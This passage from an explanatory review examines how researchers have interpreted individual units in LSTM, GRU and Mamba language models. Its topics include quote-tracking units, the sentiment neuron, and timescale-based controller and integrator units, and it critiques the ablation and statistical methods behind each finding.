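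Another of these units is active inside the double square brackets that mark a Wikipedia link. It turns on only after the second opening bracket, so some other unit probably records that the first has appeared. Karpathy calls such conclusions "slightly hand-wavy", because the network spreads much of its information across many units.

Choosing examples by eye from more than 1,000 units can also mislead, because a few units may match a pattern in one passage by chance. A unit can also follow something that merely accompanies the proposed feature. In a novel, for instance, quotations contain more words such as "I" and "you" than the narration does, so a unit that responds to conversational language would be active inside quotation marks too. Deleting an opening quotation mark while leaving the words unchanged would show whether the unit tracks the marks or the language.

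Even a unit that perfectly tracks whether the text is inside a quotation may not affect the model's prediction of the closing mark. Ablating the unit would test this, but Karpathy and colleagues report no ablations of single units. The test would set the unit to zero partway through a quotation and measure how much the probability of a closing mark changes, separately for short and long quotations.

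### Searching for patterns with LSTMVis

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) introduced a visual tool for exploring such hypotheses more systematically. The user selects a stretch of text and a threshold, and the tool finds the units that stay above the threshold throughout the stretch. The user can also require the units to be below it just before or after. The tool then searches a large text for other places where many of the same units are on and displays the 50 best matches. If the matches share a property, such as being inside parentheses, the user has a hypothesis to test.

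Strobelt and colleagues first tried this on an artificial language with up to four levels of nested parentheses. The units' states changed mostly at parentheses, and several units were on at the fourth level. In a word-level LSTM trained on Penn Treebank, they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", and all the matches they show are also noun phrases.

Strobelt and colleagues note that the tool can't confirm or refute a hypothesis, so they recorded which units were on during every multi-word phrase in an annotated part of the corpus. When they reduced these patterns to two dimensions, noun phrases and verb phrases formed largely separate groups. This is better evidence than a list of matches, although the separation could come partly from the words themselves, since noun phrases often begin with words such as "the".

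In text, they found that single units rarely had a clear meaning, except for some that followed quotes, brackets and commas. These exceptions support Karpathy and colleagues' findings on quotes and brackets, but their rarity suggests that such units are unusual. Single units were easier to interpret in a model trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some turned on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when its length varied. A single unit may be more likely to track a regular structure with a clear beginning and end.

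### How researchers found the sentiment unit

The best-known unit in a character-level model tracks sentiment. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported it in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. They trained a single-layer model with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, or 38 billion bytes. The model predicted one byte at a time, which in English usually means one character. It was a *multiplicative LSTM*, in which the current character changes how the previous outputs influence the gates. Training took about a month, with error signals travelling back at most 256 bytes.

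They then trained a simple classifier on labeled examples to predict whether a review was positive or negative from the cell states at the end of the review. The training included an *L1 penalty*, which pushes the weights of unhelpful units to zero. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the researchers to one that was highly predictive by itself.

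On IMDB film reviews, this unit's final values formed two groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A single threshold on the value classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues concluded that the unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the model retained.

They also fixed the unit's value while the model generated text. A value of 1 produced mostly positive reviews and a value of -1 produced mostly negative ones, though some negative reviews included positive sentences. Radford and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the training text, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

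This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because changing the unit changed what the model wrote. But it doesn't show how much the model normally relies on the unit, since holding its value at an extreme for an entire review is a much larger change than any that occurs in ordinary reading.

### Is sentiment stored in one unit?

Later work confirmed that the sentiment unit exists but contradicted the claim that it holds nearly all the information. Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained their own copy of the model and again found one strongly predictive unit, although its sign was reversed. They then used the original model to train classifiers with and without the sentiment unit.

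| Units available to the classifier | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Removing the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, and slightly raised it on the Stanford reviews. The other units must therefore contain nearly all the sentiment information a classifier needs. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these sets did better on the Stanford reviews than the sentiment unit alone.

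The original comparison could not have revealed this, because one unit can do almost as well as all of them together even if the others contain the same information. Radford and colleagues' result shows that the sentiment unit is an unusually compact summary, but it is not the only source, as Donnelly and Roegiest showed.

Neither result shows whether the language model depends on the unit to predict text. Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's input, so it had still affected the values of the other units. Testing this dependence would require ablating the unit inside the model, as in the experiments that identified the number units, and measuring how much worse the model predicts words such as "great" and "terrible".

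### How long does the sentiment signal last?

Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. Its value changes sharply at words such as "best" and "horrendous", and OpenAI notes that it can also change at the end of a sentence. In a sentence ending with "got lost in the film", the value falls after "lost" and again at the end.

The model performed worse on long documents. Radford and colleagues think this is because it relies mostly on the last few sentences, and OpenAI suspected it retained information poorly over hundreds to thousands of characters.

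Donnelly and Roegiest tested how much a review's ending affected classification by adding "Wonderful" to every test review. On the short Stanford reviews, the accuracy of a classifier that used the final state of all units fell from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, so it must have labeled nearly everything positive. A classifier that used each unit's average over the whole review still scored about 89 per cent. The earlier states had contained the original sentiment, but the added word outweighed it in the final state.

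On the much longer IMDB reviews, adding one word lowered accuracy only from 92.28 to 91.16 per cent, although adding ten lowered it to about 50 per cent. If the final state reflected only the last few words, one word should have lowered accuracy by a similar amount on long and short reviews. The difference suggests that sentiment can build up over a review, so that a single contrary word has little effect. But the researchers trained a separate classifier for each collection, and each classifier used all the units, so the result doesn't give a timescale for the sentiment unit. A context swap between positive and negative openings could provide one.

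## What do the remaining long-timescale units do?

Chien and colleagues acknowledge that almost all the long-timescale units they found have no known function. Among the units that earlier research had explained, only unit 1150 comes near their threshold of 7 words, so roughly 80 units in the top layer of the word-level model remain unexplained.

A context swap can find these units because it needs no hypothesis about what they store, but for the same reason it doesn't show what they store. Chien and colleagues suggest that some might track whether a passage is an assertion or a question, but did not test this. They instead examined which gates each unit influences and how removing groups of units affects prediction.

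### Do long-timescale units control other units' gates?

To see which units influence other units' gates, Chien and colleagues examined the weights from each unit to the input and forget gates of the top layer. In the word-level model, each of the 650 units has 1,300 such weights, for a total of 845,000.

They called a weight strong if it lay more than five standard deviations from the mean of its unit's weights. Only 258 weights, about 0.03 per cent, were strong. Units with longer timescales tended to have more of them, with a correlation of r = 0.31 in the word-level model and 0.24 in the character-level one. The result did not depend much on the cut-off. In the word-level model, the correlation was 0.30 with a cut-off of three standard deviations and 0.35 with four.

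These correlations are real but modest. Timescale accounts for about 10 per cent of the variation in the number of strong weights in the word-level model and 6 per cent in the character-level model. Many long-timescale units must therefore have few or no strong weights.

The measure compares each weight with the same unit's other weights, so it picks out units whose influence is concentrated on a few targets. A unit with large weights to hundreds of gates could have none that count as strong. The measure also doesn't account for how active each unit is, and a large weight has little effect if the unit's output usually stays near zero. When Lakretz and colleagues studied the number units, they multiplied each weight by the unit's highest activity.

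Unit 1150 had more strong weights than any other unit, and most of them led to units with medium or long timescales. Chien and colleagues therefore asked whether the long-timescale units form a tightly connected group.

### How Chien and colleagues identified controllers and integrators

They looked for such a group by keeping the 258 largest weights in the layer and treating each as a link between two units. This selection differs slightly from the one above because it compares weights across all units. They then applied *k-core analysis*, which removes every unit with fewer than k links. Each removal can leave other units with too few links, so the procedure repeats until every remaining unit has at least k links to other remaining units. The researchers raised k to the highest value that still left some units.

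In the word-level model, the largest possible k was 5. The remaining group contained many medium- and long-timescale units, and Chien and colleagues tentatively called its members *controller units*. The ablation test included nine of them. A group of nine needs at least 23 of its 36 possible links, counting each pair once, for every unit to be linked to at least five others.

Such a dense group would be practically impossible if the 258 links were placed at random, because each unit would have 0.8 links on average. But some units have far more large weights than others, and units with many links are likely to be linked to one another by chance. A fairer comparison would rearrange the links at random while keeping each unit's number of links. Chien and colleagues report no such test and describe the connectivity results as exploratory.

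Chien and colleagues identified *integrator units* using *multidimensional scaling*, which places units on a flat map so that those with similar patterns of weights lie close together. The controllers lay around the edge, far from most other units and from each other. Several long-timescale units lay near the center, which means that their weights to other units' gates were close to the average pattern. The researchers classed these units as integrators and included ten of them in the ablation test. According to the paper's abstract, integrators had the longest timescales in the network.

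The weights can't establish everything the two names imply. The name "integrator" implies that a unit accumulates information over a text, but Chien and colleagues selected these units for having a long memory and an unremarkable influence on two kinds of gate. The analysis leaves out the weights to output gates, to the new content for other cells, and to the vocabulary, where they raise or lower the probability of particular words. An integrator could have a distinctive role through any of these. The vocabulary weights would be a good place to start, because similar weights helped Lakretz and colleagues confirm what units 776 and 988 store.

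The classification also leaves out most of the long-timescale units. Even if all nineteen ablated units had timescales above 7 words, at least 64 of the roughly 83 would belong to neither group.

### What happened when the researchers removed them

Chien and colleagues set the nine controllers to zero and, in a separate test, the ten integrators. They compared each effect with that of removing the same number of random units from the same layer. They used 100 batches of 1,000 tokens from the Wikipedia test set. For each token, they measured how much the removal changed the probability of the word that actually came next. They averaged these changes over all tokens and, separately, over the last word of each sentence.

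The table gives the differences as *Cohen's d*, the gap between two averages divided by the typical variation between batches. A negative value means that removing the named units did more harm than removing random units. The last column converts d into the chance that a batch without the named units shows more harm than a batch without random units, assuming the batch averages follow a bell curve. 50 per cent would mean no difference.

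| Units removed | Words tested | Cohen's d | p | Chance of more harm than from random units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers | All | -4.85 | Below 0.001 | Over 99.9% |
| Integrators | All | 2.50 | Below 0.001 | 4% |
| Controllers | Last in sentence | 0.67 | Below 0.001 | 32% |
| Integrators | Last in sentence | -0.34 | 0.017 | 60% |

The controllers matter for prediction in general, but their large effect may result from how the researchers chose them. They have some of the largest weights in the layer, so removing them disturbs other units' gates more than removing typical units would. Comparing them with nine units outside the core that have equally large weights would show whether core membership matters.

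Setting a unit to zero can also do harm even if the unit carries no information. Suppose a controller's output is always 0.8 and its weight to another unit's forget gate is 3. It then adds a constant 2.4 to the total that determines the gate. If the total is 3, the gate is 0.95 and the other unit has a timescale of about 20 tokens. Without the controller, the total falls to 0.6, the gate to 0.65 and the timescale to about 2 tokens. The other unit would lose its memory even though the controller's output carried no information about the text. Replacing each controller's output with its average, instead of zero, would avoid this problem.

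Unit 1150 is a natural candidate for the core because it has the largest number of strong weights. If it was among the nine, part of the controllers' effect may come from a unit whose role researchers had already partly explained.

### How much the effect on final words supports

Removing the integrators did less harm overall than removing random units, which is surprising for units that supposedly combine information from a whole sentence. Chien and colleagues expected integrators to matter most when more context is available. The result for final words agrees with this, but it is weak evidence for several reasons.

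Chien and colleagues don't state how many random sets of units they used. Their sample of 100 is the number of text batches, and the published test statistics match a comparison between two groups of 100 batches. If they removed the same ten random units every time, the p-value of 0.017 shows only that the integrators differ from those ten units, and another ten might have given the opposite result. By comparison, Lakretz and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets to test the short-range number units.

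This result would also no longer be significant after a standard correction for the four comparisons in the table, which lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. The other three results would remain significant.

Sentences rarely end with "the" or "of", so final words include a larger share of nouns and other content words than words elsewhere do. The integrators may help predict content words wherever they occur. A researcher could separate this explanation from one based on position by comparing the same kinds of words early and late in a sentence.

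However, a d of -0.34 does not necessarily mean that the harm was tiny. A batch of 1,000 tokens contains only about 40 sentence endings if sentences average 24 words. An average over 40 words varies about five times as much between batches as an average over 1,000, which makes d smaller for the same loss of probability.

The choice of measure may also hide what the integrators do. Words that the model already predicts well dominate differences in raw probability. The table below compares two invented words by raw difference and by logarithmic loss, on which perplexity is based.

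| Word | Probability before | Probability after | Fall in probability | Increase in logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Rare | 0.0010 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.69 |

The common word counts sixty times as much as the rare one on the first measure, even though the model's prediction of the rare word has become twice as bad. Khandelwal and colleagues found that LSTMs use distant context mainly to predict rare words. If integrators carry that context, removing them could do serious damage that would barely affect the results of the test by Chien and colleagues. The finding that integrators matter less than random units therefore needs to be retested with perplexity as the measure.

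According to the main text, removing integrators reduced accuracy only for the last words of sentences. The appendix reports more carefully that removing them also lowered the probability of the correct words overall, but by less than removing random units did. The data support a difference between the two groups of units but don't establish what either group does.

### Do other models have controllers and integrators?

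Chien and colleagues repeated the connectivity analysis on the character-level LSTM and on the two models they had trained. For the GRU, which has no separate input and forget gates, they used the weights to its update gate.

| Model | Correlation between timescale and strong weights | Core units at the edge of the map | Long-timescale units at the center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level LSTM, 650 units per layer | 0.31 | Yes | Yes |
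| Character-level LSTM | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| Word-level LSTM, 100 units per layer | -0.05 (p = 0.64) | Yes | Yes |
| Word-level GRU, 650 units per layer | -0.10 (p = 0.01) | Yes | No |

No other model reproduces the whole pattern. In the GRU, units with longer timescales had slightly fewer strong weights. The smaller LSTM had no detectable relationship between timescale and the number of strong weights. Its having only 100 units doesn't fully explain this, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for its correlation, about -0.24 to 0.15, excludes the 0.31 found in the larger model.

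The smaller LSTM has several long-timescale units in the center of the map, similar to the integrators, but the character-level LSTM and the GRU have none there. Integrators therefore appeared only in the two word-level LSTMs, and Chien and colleagues tested their effect on prediction in only one of them.

Core units lay at the edge of the map in every model, but this is largely expected, because a unit with a few very large weights will have an unusual pattern almost by definition. In an early version of the GRU, the core included units with short timescales as well as long ones, so a dense core of influential units may be common in gated networks without being tied to long memory.

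Why the models differ is unclear. The GRU and the smaller LSTM both predict text considerably worse than the 650-unit LSTM, and Chien and colleagues warn that GRU weights are distributed differently, so the same cut-off may not select comparable connections. Perhaps only better-trained LSTMs develop the link between long memory and control over gates. The link could also be an accident of one training run, because the researchers analyzed a single copy of each model. Training several copies of the 650-unit LSTM from different starting weights would show whether it is.

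### Do these units need coherent sentences?

Chien and colleagues' shuffling test gives a clue about what the long-timescale units track. Some units had shorter timescales after a scrambled opening than after a replaced one, and almost all of them were long-timescale units. The researchers recommend studying these units in research on syntax.

The other units had similar timescales in both cases, so Chien and colleagues infer that the presence of individual words matters more than their order. For most units, the similarity may simply reflect short memory. They retain little beyond the last word or two of the opening, and scrambling usually changes those words just as replacement does.

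A long-timescale unit that tracks topic could also produce this result. Suppose its activity is the sum of a slow trace of which words have occurred, with a T of 20 tokens, and a fast trace of the latest words, with a T of 1 token. Replacing the opening might change the slow trace by 0.8 and the fast trace by 0.2, in which case the total difference takes about 9 tokens to halve. Scrambling the opening leaves nearly the same words in the slow trace, so it might change that trace by only 0.05 while still changing the fast trace by 0.2. The total difference then halves in just under one token. The unit would appear to depend on coherent sentences, even though its slow trace ignores word order.

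A researcher could distinguish the two with a different comparison, by scrambling two unrelated openings and following both with the same text. A unit that stores topic would still show a long-lasting difference, because the two openings contain different words, while a unit that needs coherent sentences would not. If the long-timescale units split into two groups on this test, that classification would be more informative than one based on their weights, because it would reflect what they store.

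### Do long-timescale units help predict rare words?

Mahto and colleagues provide the most direct evidence linking a unit's timescale to the kind of prediction it helps with. In their multi-timescale model, fixed gate biases give each second-layer unit a chosen timescale. They sorted the layer's 1,150 units by timescale and divided them into 23 groups of 50. Then they set the outputs of one group at a time to zero and compared the perplexity with the intact model's, separately for words in different frequency ranges.

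| Timescale of the removed units | Words whose prediction suffered most (occurrences in the training text) |
|---|---|
| 20 to 300 tokens | Rare words, including those with fewer than 100 |
| 5 to 10 tokens | Words with 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Below 1 token | The most common words, with more than 10,000 |

The published description lists words with 1,000 to 10,000 occurrences under both the long and the medium timescales. The first mention describes those words as low-frequency, so its range is probably a misprint for 100 to 1,000.

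The pattern also appeared in the model trained on WikiText-2 and in a Penn Treebank model retrained with older software. Because the groups are equal in size and differ mainly in timescale, they can be compared with one another, which avoids much of the uncertainty about random sets in Chien and colleagues' test. Perplexity also fully reflects damage to the prediction of rare words.

The result makes sense for language. A unit with a timescale below one token keeps less than 37 per cent of its state from one word to the next, so it mostly reflects the current word. The current word is often enough to predict that "of" will follow "because" or that "the" will follow "in". Predicting a rare word such as "turbine" usually requires information about the passage's topic, which a slow unit can supply.

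But the test doesn't show what the slow units store about earlier text. They might represent a general topic, or record that a particular rare word has occurred and may occur again. It would help to separate the rare words that had appeared earlier in the text from those that had not. If removing the slow units worsened predictions of only the repeated words, a record of particular words would be the better explanation.

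### Why the result may not hold for an ordinary LSTM

Before training the multi-timescale model, the researchers chose which units would be slow by fixing each unit's bias. A high bias makes a unit poorly suited to tracking the last word, and a unit with a low bias can hardly carry a topic, so units had to learn roles that roughly matched their timescales. In an ordinary LSTM, the biases are learned along with the other weights, so a unit can end up with a moderate average timescale while helping to process several kinds of words.

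An ordinary LSTM also has fewer long-timescale units. If its second layer follows the distribution that best fitted the model's timescales, about 35 of the 1,150 units there have a T above 10 tokens, compared with about 340 in the multi-timescale model, so even the slowest group of 50 would include some fairly fast units. Mahto and colleagues found that the ordinary model's slow units are spread more evenly across its three layers, so removing units from the second layer alone would leave many of them in place.

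There is still some reason to expect a similar pattern in ordinary LSTMs, because they also use distant context for rare words. But that information could be spread across many units rather than concentrated in a small group. Mahto and colleagues report no matching ablation of their ordinary model. To run one, they would need to sort the units of all three layers by average forget gate value, remove them in small groups, and compare the effects with those of removing random groups from the same layers.

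### Long-memory channels that store a fact

A test on newer models suggests a better way to tell whether a network uses the information its slow units hold. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Mamba models lists of 8 to 128 short facts, such as "Mike likes Sara", and asked them to complete one of the facts. The models best recalled facts near the beginning and end of the list.

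They classified a channel as long-memory if more than 70 per cent of its stored numbers would retain at least 70 per cent of their value from the start of the list to the question. If each fact takes four tokens and decay is constant, this requires a T of about 90 tokens for a list of 8 facts and about 1,400 for a list of 128. Both are much stricter than the 7-word threshold for LSTM units. In a 7-billion-parameter model, such channels were sparse and concentrated in certain layers, especially layer 17.

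Airlangga and colleagues then set the decay factors of the long-memory channels to zero in the three layers that had the most of them. They did this while the model read the first fact, to keep that fact out of the channels' later state. Recall of the first fact fell sharply. The same intervention on an equal number of random channels had little effect.

The random comparison is a weaker test than it seems, because most random channels would no longer have held the first fact anyway. Even so, the fall in recall is good evidence that the model reads distant facts from its slow channels, not just that these channels can hold them.

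The same approach would suit the unexplained LSTM units. A researcher could erase the integrators' cell states once, early in a long sentence, and let the units work normally afterward, instead of silencing them for a whole text. Any loss of accuracy twenty words later would come from information the units had been holding or had already passed on to other units, and the kinds of words affected would indicate what that information was.
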